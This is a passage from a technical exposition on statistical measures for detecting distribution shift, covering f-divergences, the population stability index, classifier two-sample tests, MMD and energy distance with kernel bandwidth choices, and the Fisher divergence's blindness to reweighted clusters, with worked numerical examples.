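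If the ratio is close to 1 everywhere, the smooth divergences in the table are nearly the same measure. Write r(x) = 1 + u(x), with u small. Taylor's expansion gives

f(1 + u) ≈ f(1) + f′(1) u + ½ f″(1) u².

The first term is zero by definition, and the second averages to zero because u = r − 1 has mean zero under p. This leaves ½ f″(1) times the average of u², and that average is the chi-square divergence. Sason (2018) proves this in *On f-Divergences* for a production distribution that mixes a shrinking share of another distribution into the reference, provided the ratio of that other distribution to the reference is bounded. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) gives a version for shifts that are not vanishingly small. If r stays between two limits, an f-divergence lies between two multiples of chi-square that depend on those limits. In the brightness ripple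 of the previous section, where r varied between 0.86 and 1.14, KL(q, p) must lie between 0.44 and 0.58 times chi-square.

Dividing each row of the table by its last column shows how far the agreement extends. The rescaled values range from 0.61 for KL(p, q) to 1 for chi-square at a ratio of 2, and from 189 to 9,801 at a ratio of 100. So the choice of smooth f-divergence hardly matters for mild shifts, but it does matter where production inputs are many times more or less common than reference inputs, usually in the tails or in regions that only one distribution covers.

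Shift A, which moves the mean of a standard normal variable to 0.05, gives a chi-square divergence of 0.0025 and an unbinned PSI of 0.0025. Shift B, which raises the standard deviation to 1.1, gives a chi-square divergence of 0.023 and a PSI of 0.018, because the density ratio rises in the tails and reaches 3.6 at x = 4. If the standard deviation rose to 1.42, chi-square would be infinite, while KL(q, p) would be only about 0.16.

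Total variation does not follow the expansion because the function that defines it has a kink at 1. Halving a small shift in the mean halves total variation but divides the other divergences by four.

### Inputs that vanish and inputs that are new

Infinite values also arise when one distribution includes inputs that the other never produces. Suppose 10% of the roadside camera's reference photographs are night scenes and the production sample has none. KL(q, p) is then log(1/0.9) = 0.105, but KL(p, q) is infinite. If the night scenes appear only in production, the two values swap. The PSI is infinite in both cases. Jensen-Shannon is 0.036 in both, and it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. Squared Hellinger cannot exceed 2, and total variation cannot exceed 1.

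Software needs a rule for empty bins, and that rule can matter more than the choice of divergence. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) gives a PSI formula that drops any category with no production inputs. With that formula, a fall in night scenes from 10% to 1% gives a PSI of 0.22, but a fall to zero gives only 0.01. A detector would therefore raise an alarm as night scenes became rare, then stop once they had all gone. Some programs instead add a small count to empty bins, and the result then depends on the size of that count.

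The f-divergences ignore how far apart inputs lie because an input's position affects the formula only through the density ratio at that point. Binning doesn't change this, and Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, objects that the PSI treats every variable as categorical, ignoring the order of its bins. If 5% of all inputs leave the lowest of ten equally populated bins, the PSI is 0.055 whether they move to the next bin or to the highest one. This insensitivity helps when extreme values are only recording errors, and NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* advises against the Wasserstein distance for data that can contain extreme outliers.

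### Bins and the population stability index

*Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, in the manual for the statistics package Minitab, describes the usual practice of forming ten bins that each hold about 10% of the reference inputs. For a standard normal reference, the bin boundaries are 0, ±0.25, ±0.52, ±0.84 and ±1.28. The table shows the share of production inputs in each of the five upper bins under shifts A and B.

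| Bin | Reference | A: location | B: spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 10% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.25 to 0.52 | 10% | 10.2% | 9.2% |
| 0.52 to 0.84 | 10% | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| 0.84 to 1.28 | 10% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Above 1.28 | 10% | 10.9% | 12.2% |

For shift B, the top bin contributes (0.122 − 0.1) × log(1.22) = 0.0044, and the other four upper bins add 0.0018. The lower half mirrors the upper half, so the PSI is 0.012. For shift A, the same sum over all ten bins is 0.0024. Binning lowers the value by about 4% for shift A and about a third for shift B, because everything beyond 1.28 falls into one bin, which averages the largest ratios with smaller ones. Shift C, the two humps, has a PSI of 0.045.

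All three values are far below the usual limits. Potgieter and colleagues trace those limits, and the name of the index, to Lewis (1994). In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 requires investigation, and a PSI above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not derive these numbers from a size of shift or a false alarm rate. Minitab's limits are 0.1 and 0.2. With ten equal bins and a normal variable, the PSI reaches 0.10 only when the mean moves by about a third of a standard deviation or the standard deviation grows by about a third.

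The limits are unreliable for small samples too. Potgieter and colleagues simulated production samples and compared them with known reference proportions. With ten bins, 50 inputs and no shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of simulations. With 500 inputs it almost never did. When they simulated a shift with a true PSI of 0.1, the measured PSI crossed 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 and 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the 0.03% as a failure to detect the shift, but a rule that tolerates values up to 0.25 ought to tolerate a true value of 0.1, so the defect is the high rate at 50 inputs. According to Minitab's manual, the PSI tends to increase with sample size, but chance differences actually make it larger in small samples. If nothing has shifted, its expected value is about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for B bins and samples of n and m inputs.

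Setting the threshold from the PSI's distribution under no shift removes this problem. With no shift, the PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten bins and 10,000 inputs in each sample, the 5% threshold is 0.0034, about a thirtieth of Lewis's lower limit. At this threshold, the PSI almost always detects shift B and detects shift A about two thirds of the time.

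With such large samples, a significance test also detects shifts too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose a chi-square statistic that tests whether any category's share has moved by more than a stated tolerance. However, they recommend setting the tolerance to a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. In their examples, it allows a change of about two borrowers in a category of ten, but only 15 in a category of 500.

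The number of bins determines which shifts the test can detect. The table gives the power of a PSI test at the 5% level with equal-probability bins and 10,000 inputs in each sample. The ripple is the tenth cosine pattern from the previous section.

| Bins | PSI threshold | A: location | B: spread | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0008 | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 66% | over 99% | 5% |
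| 20 | 0.0060 | 51% | over 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 22% | over 99% | 90% |

Two bins are best for shift A because a change in the mean moves inputs across the median, and each extra bin adds noise. They can't detect shift B, which leaves half the inputs on each side of the median. Ten bins miss the ripple at any sample size because each bin contains exactly one excess and one matching deficit, which cancel. Moving the boundaries by a quarter of a ripple's length would reveal it.

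The same noise affects variables with many categories. NannyML compared samples of 7,000 inputs over 200 categories, one of which had become much more common. Chance differences in the other categories kept the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances from detecting the change, but a measure that uses only the largest change in any category's share detected it.

*Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) ran continuous and binned tests on the same data and found that binning reduced power somewhat in all but a few cases. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing the ungrouped values as well as the groups that a credit model uses. The grouped test is closer to what affects the model's output, while the ungrouped test can give early warning of movement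 within a group.

A test can also avoid fixed bin boundaries by trying every possible one. Jager and Wellner (2007), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests via Phi-Divergences*, split a variable into two bins at each possible point, compute an f-divergence for each split, and take the largest. The chi-square function gives a version of the Anderson-Darling test that uses the largest weighted gap instead of the average. Kullback-Leibler and Hellinger functions give similar tests. All of them work best on changes in the tails, and Jager and Wellner acknowledge that the tests may have no large-sample power against many small changes in the middle of the distribution.

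### The classifier two-sample test

Bins become impractical when inputs have many features, because their number multiplies with each feature. A classifier two-sample test trains a model to find the regions where the two distributions differ:

1. Label every reference input 0 and every production input 1.
2. Set aside half of each sample and train a classifier on the rest.
3. Measure how often the classifier labels the held-out inputs correctly.
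4. Raise an alarm if this accuracy exceeds 50% by more than chance would explain.

The classifier's accuracy must be measured on held-out inputs. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) points out that with many features, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy on its training data for the true labels and for any permutation of them, so the test has no power.

The best possible accuracy depends only on total variation. Let R be the region in which a classifier answers "production". With samples of equal size, its accuracy is

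½ (probability of R under q) + ½ (1 − probability of R under p) = ½ + ½ ∫ over R of (q(x) − p(x)) dx.

The integral is largest when R contains exactly the inputs with q(x) > p(x), and its value is then the total variation, TV. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2, which is 51.0% on shift A, 52.3% on shift B and 55.8% on shift C. *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* (2010) gives the equivalent result that twice the lowest possible error rate is 1 − TV. Since no classifier can exceed the best possible accuracy, any classifier's true accuracy gives a lower bound on TV.

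Accuracy discards information, because an input with a predicted probability of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.99. An ideal classifier's score, its predicted probability that an input comes from production, is

s(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) = r(x)/(1 + r(x)).

The classifier's score s determines the density ratio, r = s/(1 − s), so a score of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.99 gives 99. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, use the difference between the two held-out samples' average scores as the test statistic. They show that accuracy is the special case in which each score is first rounded to 0 or 1. They also prove that training a model to minimise squared error yields the score with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, and hence the highest power in large samples.

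Using the classifier's score instead of its accuracy also changes which divergence the test depends on. The signal from accuracy is proportional to total variation. For the best score, a lemma of Kübler and colleagues implies that the squared signal-to-noise ratio is Δ/(2 − Δ), where Δ is the f-divergence with f(t) = (t − 1)²/(t + 1). Sason lists this divergence as triangular discrimination. It is approximately half of chi-square when density ratios are near 1, but it never exceeds 2.

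Suppose shift A occurs, each sample has 10,000 inputs, half of them held out, and training on the other half yields the best possible classifier. Its accuracy is then 2.0 standard errors above chance, and a one-sided test raises an alarm 64% of the time. Its average scores on the two samples differ by 2.5 standard errors, so a test on those scores raises an alarm 80% of the time. A direct comparison of means on all the data reached 3.5 standard errors, so a user who knows what kind of shift to expect loses power by training a classifier. Kübler and colleagues make the same point and recommend the t-test when only the mean of a normal distribution can change.

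On shift A, accuracy would need about 57% more held-out inputs to match the score. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) gives a compatible result for normal data with many features and a known covariance, where the accuracy of a linear classifier detects shifts in the mean at the best possible rate, apart from a constant factor. The paper cautions that this factor may matter when samples are small. Accuracy also has few possible values in small samples. With 40 held-out inputs, the probability of getting at least 26 correct by chance is 4.0%, and the probability of getting at least 25 correct is 7.7%, so a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually has a rate of 4.0%.

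A classifier-based test can detect only differences that its classifier has learned. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024) shows that accuracy can stay at 50% for two clearly different distributions when the samples are too small or the neural network is poorly chosen. An accuracy of 50% therefore does not show that the distributions are equal, even though the test's false alarm rate is still correct.

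Kübler and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence with AutoML, software that selects and tunes models automatically. They limited it to five minutes. In 2022 they repeated Rabanser and colleagues' image experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The shifts included noise, rotations, adversarial changes and the removal of one class, and most of them affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the production images. The table shows the share of shifts detected for different numbers of production images.

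| Test | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML regression on pixels, score | 24% | 46% | 67% | 87% |
| AutoML classifier on pixels, score | 19% | 46% | 67% | 87% |
| Same AutoML classifier, accuracy | 14% | 43% | 59% | 86% |
| Classifier with one fixed design, accuracy | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| KS tests on a pretrained classifier's outputs | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD with several bandwidths combined | 28% | 43% | 58% | 79% |

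The score did better than accuracy at every sample size, though by only one point at 10,000 images. Automatic tuning made a larger difference, doubling the accuracy test's detection rate at 100 images. With up to 1,000 images, the KS tests matched or beat AutoML run on pixels, helped by a representation that a network had learned from tens of thousands of labelled images.

When Kübler and colleagues gave AutoML a pretrained classifier's outputs instead of pixels, its detection rate for a missing class rose from 50% to 77% at 100 images. For the weakest noise, its detection rate fell from 80% to 3% at 10,000 images, because the noise altered the pixels but barely changed the classifier's outputs.

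## Kernel and energy distances, and how bandwidth sets what they see

A classifier two-sample test uses training data to learn where two distributions differ. A kernel test needs no training, but its user must choose in advance a formula for how similar two inputs are. The test then checks whether inputs are more similar to their own sample than to the other. The formula usually contains a length scale, the bandwidth, which largely determines which shifts the test can detect.

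### MMD from pairwise similarities

The most common formula is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / (2h²)),

where h is the bandwidth. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs one bandwidth apart and 0.01 for inputs three bandwidths apart.

Every kernel corresponds to a list of features, and the similarity of two inputs is the sum of the products of their features. The simple kernel k(x, y) = xy has one feature, x itself. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many, one for each j = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

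exp(−x²/(2h²)) × (x/h)^j / √(j!).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) averages each feature over each sample and measures the distance between the two lists of averages. With the kernel xy, this distance is the absolute difference between the two sample means.

A program never has to compute the features, because multiplying out the squared distance leaves only similarities. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, give the usual unbiased estimate:

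MMD² ≈ average similarity of two reference inputs + average similarity of two production inputs − 2 × average similarity of a reference input and a production input.

For example, with a bandwidth of 1, the six pairs of inputs in the reference sample 1, 2, 3, 5 have an average similarity of 0.249, and so do the six pairs in the production sample 4, 6, 7, 8. The 16 mixed pairs average 0.133, so the estimate is 0.249 + 0.249 − 2 × 0.133 = 0.23. If nothing has shifted, the estimate averages zero and is often negative.

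The witness function at a point t uses the same similarities: it is the average similarity of t to the production inputs minus its average similarity to the reference inputs. In the example, it is −0.52 at t = 2, zero at 4.5 and 0.52 at 7. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, divide this function by the MMD, so that its average over the production inputs minus its average over the reference inputs equals the MMD.

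The number of similarities grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 10,000 inputs require about 200 million. A permutation test can reuse them but must still sum them again for every reassignment. Chatterjee and Ramdas avoid the reassignments by taking the inputs in pairs, one from each sample. They estimate the witness function from the earlier pairs, measure the difference between its values at the two inputs in the next pair, and average these differences. When nothing has shifted, this average divided by its estimated standard deviation approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the threshold comes from a table. They report only a small loss of power compared with the ordinary test. Faster versions that compare inputs only within small blocks lose much more power.

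### Energy distance

Energy distance uses distances instead of similarities:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between a reference and a production input − average distance between two reference inputs − average distance between two production inputs.

Gábor Székely introduced the energy distance in the 1980s. It is zero only if the distributions are equal, provided that the average distances are finite. Some authors take the square root.

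Chatterjee and Ramdas point out that energy distance is twice the squared MMD for the kernel

k(x, y) = ½ (|x| + |y| − |x − y|).

Combining the three averages cancels the terms |x| and |y| and leaves only the distances. Energy distance is therefore an MMD with a particular kernel that has no bandwidth.

In one dimension, energy distance is also twice the area under the squared gap between the cumulative distribution functions, 2 ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx. Both formulas give 4 for the eight inputs above. Pairs with one input from each sample are 3.625 apart on average. Within each sample the average is 1.625, counting each input's zero distance from itself, so the energy distance is 2 × 3.625 − 2 × 1.625 = 4. The gap between the two functions is 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on the seven unit intervals from 1 to 8. The squares of these gaps add up to 2, and twice that is 4.

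In one dimension, energy distance adds up the squared gap between the two cumulative distribution functions along the axis, while the Cramér-von Mises statistic averages it over the inputs. Energy distance therefore gives more weight to gaps in the tails and, like the Wasserstein distance, depends on how far out an extreme value lies. With a Gaussian kernel, an input ten bandwidths from all the others counts the same as one a thousand bandwidths away, because its similarity to them is practically zero in both cases.

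### The frequency view

A second way to write the MMD explains what the bandwidth does. The Gaussian kernel is an average of cosine waves:

exp(−d²/(2h²)) = average of cos(ωd), where the frequency ω follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/h.

For a difference d = x − y, the cosine splits into products:

cos(ω(x − y)) = cos(ωx) cos(ωy) + sin(ωx) sin(ωy).

If x and y are independent, the average of each product is the product of the averages. Let c_p(ω) and s_p(ω) be the averages of cos(ωx) and sin(ωx) under the reference distribution, and c_q(ω) and s_q(ω) the averages under the production distribution. Together, the two averages form a distribution's characteristic function. Substituting them into the formula for MMD² gives a perfect square at each frequency:

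MMD² = average over ω of [(c_q(ω) − c_p(ω))² + (s_q(ω) − s_p(ω))²].

Squared MMD is a weighted sum of squared differences between characteristic functions, with weights determined by the kernel. Low frequencies correspond to coarse differences and high frequencies to fine ones. The Gaussian kernel's weight at frequency ω is proportional to exp(−h²ω²/2), so a wider bandwidth h suppresses fine differences more strongly.

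If the peaks of the earlier brightness ripple were evenly spaced, 0.6 apart, its frequency would be 2π/0.6, or about 10.5. Relative to its weight at frequency zero, the kernel's weight at this frequency is 0.58 for h = 0.1, 0.007 for h = 0.3 and about 10⁻²⁴ for h = 1.

Energy distance has a similar formula in one dimension, with a fixed weight of 1/(πω²) at frequency ω. Doubling the frequency divides the weight by four, so energy distance gives more weight to coarse differences, but the weight falls much more slowly than a Gaussian kernel's. The test also gives the same result in any units, because measuring every input in centimetres instead of metres multiplies both the statistic and its threshold by 100.

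### Bandwidth and shifts A, B and C

The table applies both measures to shifts A, B and C from the first section. The last column is for the ripple with peaks 0.6 apart. Each entry is the expected statistic with 10,000 inputs per sample, divided by the statistic's standard deviation when nothing has shifted. On this scale, the 5% threshold lies between about 1.6 and 2.0.

| Measure | A: location | B: spread | C: shape | Ripple |
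|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, h = 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 66 | 6.9 |
| MMD, h = 0.3 | 2.9 | 14 | 103 | 0.2 |
| MMD, h = 1 | 6.3 | 23 | 38 | 0.0 |
| MMD, h = 3 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| MMD, h = 10 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Energy distance | 7.9 | 15 | 32 | 0.3 |

The best bandwidth for detecting a change gets narrower as the change gets finer. The characteristic functions differ most at a frequency of about 1.0 for shift A, 1.3 for shift B, 2.5 for shift C and 10.5 for the ripple. No single bandwidth in the table reliably detects all four. The narrowest comes closest, but it misses shift A more than half the time. Energy distance does well on the first three shifts but misses the ripple.

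With a very wide kernel, the test becomes a comparison of means. When h is much larger than the distances between inputs, the similarity is approximately 1 − (x − y)²/(2h²). The constants cancel in the formula for MMD², and so do the terms in x² and y², which leaves

MMD² ≈ (difference in means)² / h².

At h = 10, the test detects shift A as well as a direct comparison of means, which raises an alarm 94% of the time. In the frequency view, as ω approaches zero, the squared difference shrinks like ω² for a change in the mean and ω⁴ for a change in the variance. For shift C it shrinks like ω⁸, because the first three moments match the reference.

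A very narrow kernel has the opposite problem, because almost every similarity is zero. Suppose each sample holds 100 standard normal inputs and h is 0.001. Of the 4,950 pairs within a sample, only about three lie within one bandwidth of each other, so the result depends largely on which inputs happen to fall close together by chance.

Such a test is useful mainly for detecting near-duplicates. Suppose a logging fault stores ten of the roadside camera's photographs twice in the production sample, and no other photographs are close to each other. When a permutation test reassigns photographs at random, both copies of a photograph land in the same sample about half the time, so this happens for all ten in only about one reassignment in 1,000. The test would raise an alarm, although a direct search for duplicates would be simpler.

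### The median rule

Most users set the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of inputs in the pooled samples. Chatterjee and Ramdas use this rule for all the kernel tests in one of their comparisons. For standard normal data the median distance is 0.95, close to h = 1 in the table, so the rule works well on shifts A, B and C.

The median heuristic fails when the change is much finer than the overall spread of the data. The Gaussian kernel gives some weight to every frequency, so its MMD is zero only for equal distributions and the test is consistent. With h = 1, however, the test would need about 10¹⁸ inputs in each sample to detect the ripple. Clustered data cause a similar failure. If the inputs form three equal clusters far apart, two thirds of pairs span two clusters, so the median pairwise distance is roughly the distance between clusters. A change in the shape of one cluster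 then has almost no effect on the MMD.

The median distance also settles at a fixed value as the samples grow, whereas in theory the bandwidth should shrink, because larger samples can reveal finer differences. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur derive a bandwidth proportional to N^(−2/(4s + d)), where N is the total number of inputs, d is the number of variables and s is the smoothness of the difference between the densities. With one variable and s = 2, the bandwidth should be about 40% narrower for ten times as many inputs.

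*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly power can depend on the bandwidth. The test was for closeness within a tolerance rather than equality, so the null hypothesis was that two distributions are no further apart than a given pair. In the experiment, the pair that set the tolerance and the pair that the test was supposed to detect both consisted of two-dimensional normal distributions with means 0.2 apart. Each variable had a variance of 0.30 in the first pair and 0.10 in the second. The samples had 150 inputs, and the significance level was 5%.

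| Bandwidth, as a multiple of the median distance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of MMD | 79% | 90% | 77% | 33% | 4% |
| Power of norm-adaptive MMD | 80% | 92% | 86% | 52% | 8% |

The collapse at wide bandwidths probably occurred because a wide kernel compares means, and the means were equally far apart in both pairs, so the MMD hardly distinguished one pair from the other. If the same experiment were run as an ordinary two-sample test, wide bandwidths would probably work better, because the two distributions in the second pair differ only in their means, as in shift A. The results therefore show that the median can be a poor choice, but not that 0.3 times the median is a good one for a shift detector.

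The norm-adaptive version in the second row addresses another weakness of tolerances. Zhou and colleagues built pairs of distributions with a squared MMD of 0.005 and found that, with 50 inputs per sample, the pairs whose inputs were more alike within each sample were easier to tell apart. Their version gives such pairs a larger value by dividing the squared MMD by 4 minus the sum of the two average within-sample similarities (for a kernel with a maximum of 1). An operator who sets one MMD limit for several data streams has the same problem, because the same value can mean an obvious shift in one stream and a barely detectable one in another.

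### Combined and learned kernels

One remedy is to try several bandwidths. MMDAgg, a test by Schrab and colleagues, runs an MMD test at each bandwidth in a collection and raises an alarm if any test rejects at a stricter level. The simplest correction divides the overall level by the number of tests, so with ten bandwidths each test runs at 0.5%. The power of the widest kernel on shift A then falls from 94% to 77%, but the combined test can detect changes at any of the ten scales. Corrections that allow for the overlap between the tests lose less power. MMDFuse, by Biggs and colleagues, combines the statistics using a soft maximum, a smooth function that the largest values dominate, and needs only one permutation test.

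Another remedy is to learn the kernel. The user sets aside part of both samples, uses it to find the kernel with the highest estimated signal-to-noise ratio, and tests on the rest. Setting aside half the data would reduce the power on shift A from 94% to 71%, even with the best kernel.

Zhou and colleagues compared four types of learned kernel. The Laplace kernel replaces the Gaussian kernel's squared distance with the absolute distance. The Mahalanobis kernel is a Gaussian kernel with a separate bandwidth for each of several learned directions. The deep kernel first passes the inputs through a neural network. The table shows the power of the ordinary MMD test with each kernel. Sample sizes may differ between datasets, so the comparison is between kernels within a row.

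| Data | Gaussian | Laplace | Mahalanobis | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mixtures, 2 variables | 60% | 36% | 100% | 86% |
| Particle-physics measurements, 4 variables | 56% | 56% | 90% | 80% |
| Normal mixtures, 10 variables | 71% | 9% | 80% | 33% |
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 41% | 87% | 97% | 46% |
| Real and generated CIFAR-10 images | 22% | over 99% | 98% | over 99% |

The deep kernel was the most flexible, but it had less than half the power of the plain Gaussian kernel on the ten-variable mixtures, whereas the Mahalanobis kernel did well throughout. Learning a deep kernel is also slow. In another experiment, with 400 inputs per sample, the deep-kernel test took 1,025 seconds, compared with 24 for MMDAgg and 28 for MMDFuse. A detector that runs every day could reuse a kernel learned from earlier shifts, but that kernel might be poorly suited to the next shift.

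### Changing the kernel or changing the weights

The other remedies adjust the weights inside the MMD. In large samples, squared MMD is approximately a weighted sum of squared components, like the Cramér-von Mises statistic, and the weights decrease from one component to the next. For a Gaussian kernel and standard normal data, each weight is very roughly 90% of the one before at bandwidth h = 0.1, 38% at h = 1 and 9% at h = 3. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur attribute the weakness of MMD to this decline. A difference in the later components adds so little to the statistic that the test needs many more inputs to detect it.

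Spectral regularization keeps the kernel but raises the later weights. The simplest form, Tikhonov regularization, replaces each weight w with w/(w + λ), where λ is a small number the user chooses. With λ = 0.01, the weights 0.3, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 become 0.97, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, so the first weight goes from 300 times the last to about 11 times. As λ approaches zero, all the weights approach 1, and the measure becomes proportional to triangular discrimination, the f-divergence that determined the power of the best classifier's score.

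Smaller values of λ also let in more noise. Neyman's smooth test lost power on shift A for the same reason when it gave ten components equal weight. Another drawback is that the program has to estimate the components. If it estimates them from a mixture of both samples, as Hagrass and Sriperumbudur assume in one version, the test cannot reuse those inputs. A detector's operator usually has plenty of reference inputs and might estimate the components from those alone, but the theory for that choice typically requires a limit on the density ratio, and a new kind of input in production could exceed any limit.

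Some researchers narrowed the bandwidth as samples grew, while others separately developed ways to regularize a fixed kernel. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur prove that, for kernels that depend only on x − y, both approaches are ways to meet the same condition. Apart from a constant factor, λ must not exceed the kernel's weight at any frequency up to a limit, and this limit rises as the difference to be detected shrinks. Narrowing the bandwidth helps meet the condition by raising the kernel's weight at high frequencies, and regularization helps by lowering λ.

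The choice then depends on the kernel. The Laplace kernel's weight falls roughly as 1/ω², so a fixed bandwidth with a shrinking λ can reach the best possible rate of detection. With a Gaussian kernel, λ would have to be exponentially small. For 20,000 inputs in total, the smallest usable λ is around 0.0005, ignoring constants. At h = 1 and the ripple's frequency, the Laplace kernel's weight is about 0.02, well above that λ, while the Gaussian kernel's is about 10⁻²⁴, far below it. In this analysis, a Gaussian bandwidth therefore has to shrink even with regularization, although the analysis does not rule out a better method. The ordinary MMD test has no λ to adjust, so narrowing the bandwidth is the only option with any kernel.

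Hagrass and Sriperumbudur recommend trying a grid of values for both λ and the bandwidth. Their new results are theoretical and concern the hardest differences in a broad class, so they don't show which setting is best for a particular shift. The grid also requires more computation. With ten values of each and the simple correction, every test runs at a level of 0.05%, and a permutation test needs at least 1,999 random reassignments to produce a p-value that small.

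Researchers also disagree about the best way to regularize. Sang, Lin and Zhu (2025), in *Integral-Operator-Based Spectral Algorithms for Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, argue that the power of the Tikhonov form stops improving once the difference is smooth enough. For tests against a known reference distribution, they propose a wider family of formulas, including one that drops small components. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur, in a different setup, find no such limit. They obtain the same rates for every formula that meets their condition, including Tikhonov's. The condition requires some weight on every component, so it excludes the formula that drops small ones.

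By contrast, Cui, Li and Song (2025), in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, regard the later components mainly as noise, and their test keeps only the first few. If the whole difference lies in those first few, dropping the rest reduces the noise and leaves the signal unchanged. Cui and colleagues also prove that the leading components change little when the bandwidth changes slightly, so the choice of bandwidth matters less. The test needs a separate training sample to choose how many components to keep.

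Dropping components removes more noise when the weights fall slowly, as they do with a narrow bandwidth or many variables. For standard normal data and h = 1, the first two components account for 98% of the variance of the MMD statistic when nothing has shifted, so dropping the others removes almost no noise. Cui and colleagues concede that their test has no useful power when the difference lies in the components it drops, but they argue that the ordinary MMD test would also do badly there, and that the differences in their simulations were often in the leading components. Both tests miss the ripple at h = 1, for example, but an ordinary MMD test with h = 0.1 detects it easily.

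## Data in several clusters: lost, new and reweighted clusters

Real inputs often form several clusters with few inputs in between, because they come from distinct classes, sites or groups of users. For example, a roadside camera's photographs divide into day and night scenes, and a hospital network's scans may divide by scanner brand.

Clusters can change in three ways even if each one keeps its shape. A cluster can disappear, as when the camera stops working after dark. A new one can appear in a gap between clusters, as when a faulty light sensor produces half-dark pictures, between day and night. Or the proportions of data in each cluster can change, as when the nights grow longer.

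### Moving inputs between clusters

Suppose the reference inputs form two normal clusters with standard deviation 1, with 20% of inputs in the cluster centred at −5 and 80% in the one centred at 5. In production, these shares are swapped. Zhang, Barber and colleagues use this pair of distributions as their main example in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (2022).

Between the clusters, the cumulative distribution function is 0.2 for the reference and 0.8 for production, so the KS gap is 0.6. Total variation is also 0.6. The Wasserstein distance is 6, because 60% of the inputs move 10 units. The KS test would almost always detect this change with only 50 inputs in each sample.

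The KS test is less likely to detect a new cluster between two old ones than the same share of inputs moving from one old cluster to the other. Suppose the reference has two equal clusters at −5 and 5, and 2% of the production inputs, taken equally from both, form a cluster at 0. The production curve is then 0.49 just to the left of the new cluster and 0.51 just to the right, while the reference curve is 0.50 on both sides. The KS gap is 0.01, half the share of inputs that moved. The Kuiper statistic is 0.02 because it adds the gaps below and above the reference curve. If the same 2% had moved from one old cluster to the other, the KS gap would have been 0.02. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the KS test detects that move about 75% of the time and the new cluster about 40% of the time.

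### The Fisher divergence

The Fisher divergence compares the slopes of log densities. The score of a distribution is the derivative of its log density. For a normal cluster with centre c and standard deviation 1, the score at x is c − x. Write s_p for the reference score and s_q for the production score. Then

Fisher divergence = ½ × average of (s_q(x) − s_p(x))²,

where the average runs over either the production or the reference distribution.

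Statisticians like the score because many models give a density only up to an unknown constant factor, and taking the derivative of the logarithm removes that factor. But it also removes a cluster's share. Near −5, the reference density is practically 0.2 times a normal density, and the production density is practically 0.8 times the same one. The log densities differ by the constant log 4, so their slopes are equal.

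The two scores differ only around 0, where the main influence on the score switches from one cluster to the other. The difference is 6 at x = 0, 0.25 at ±0.5 and 0.002 at ±1. Only about three inputs in a million lie within 0.5 of zero, so the Fisher divergence is about 0.00001. Shift A, which moves every input by 0.05, has a Fisher divergence of 0.00125, more than 100 times as large. The Fisher divergence becomes less sensitive to the change in shares as the clusters move apart. With the same shares, it is 0.14 for centres at ±2 and 0.018 for centres at ±3.

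The table compares the three kinds of change.

| Change | KS | Total variation | Wasserstein | Fisher, averaged over production | Fisher, averaged over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted: shares go from 20% and 80% to 80% and 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Lost: the 20% cluster disappears | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.000006 | 10 |
| New: 2% appear midway between two equal clusters | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.008 |

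When a cluster disappears, the two scores disagree mainly where it used to be. Production has no inputs there, so the disagreement averaged over production is almost zero, while the average over the reference is large. A new cluster in the gap between existing clusters puts production inputs where the scores disagree, so the production average includes that disagreement. Reweighting the clusters leaves both averages close to zero.

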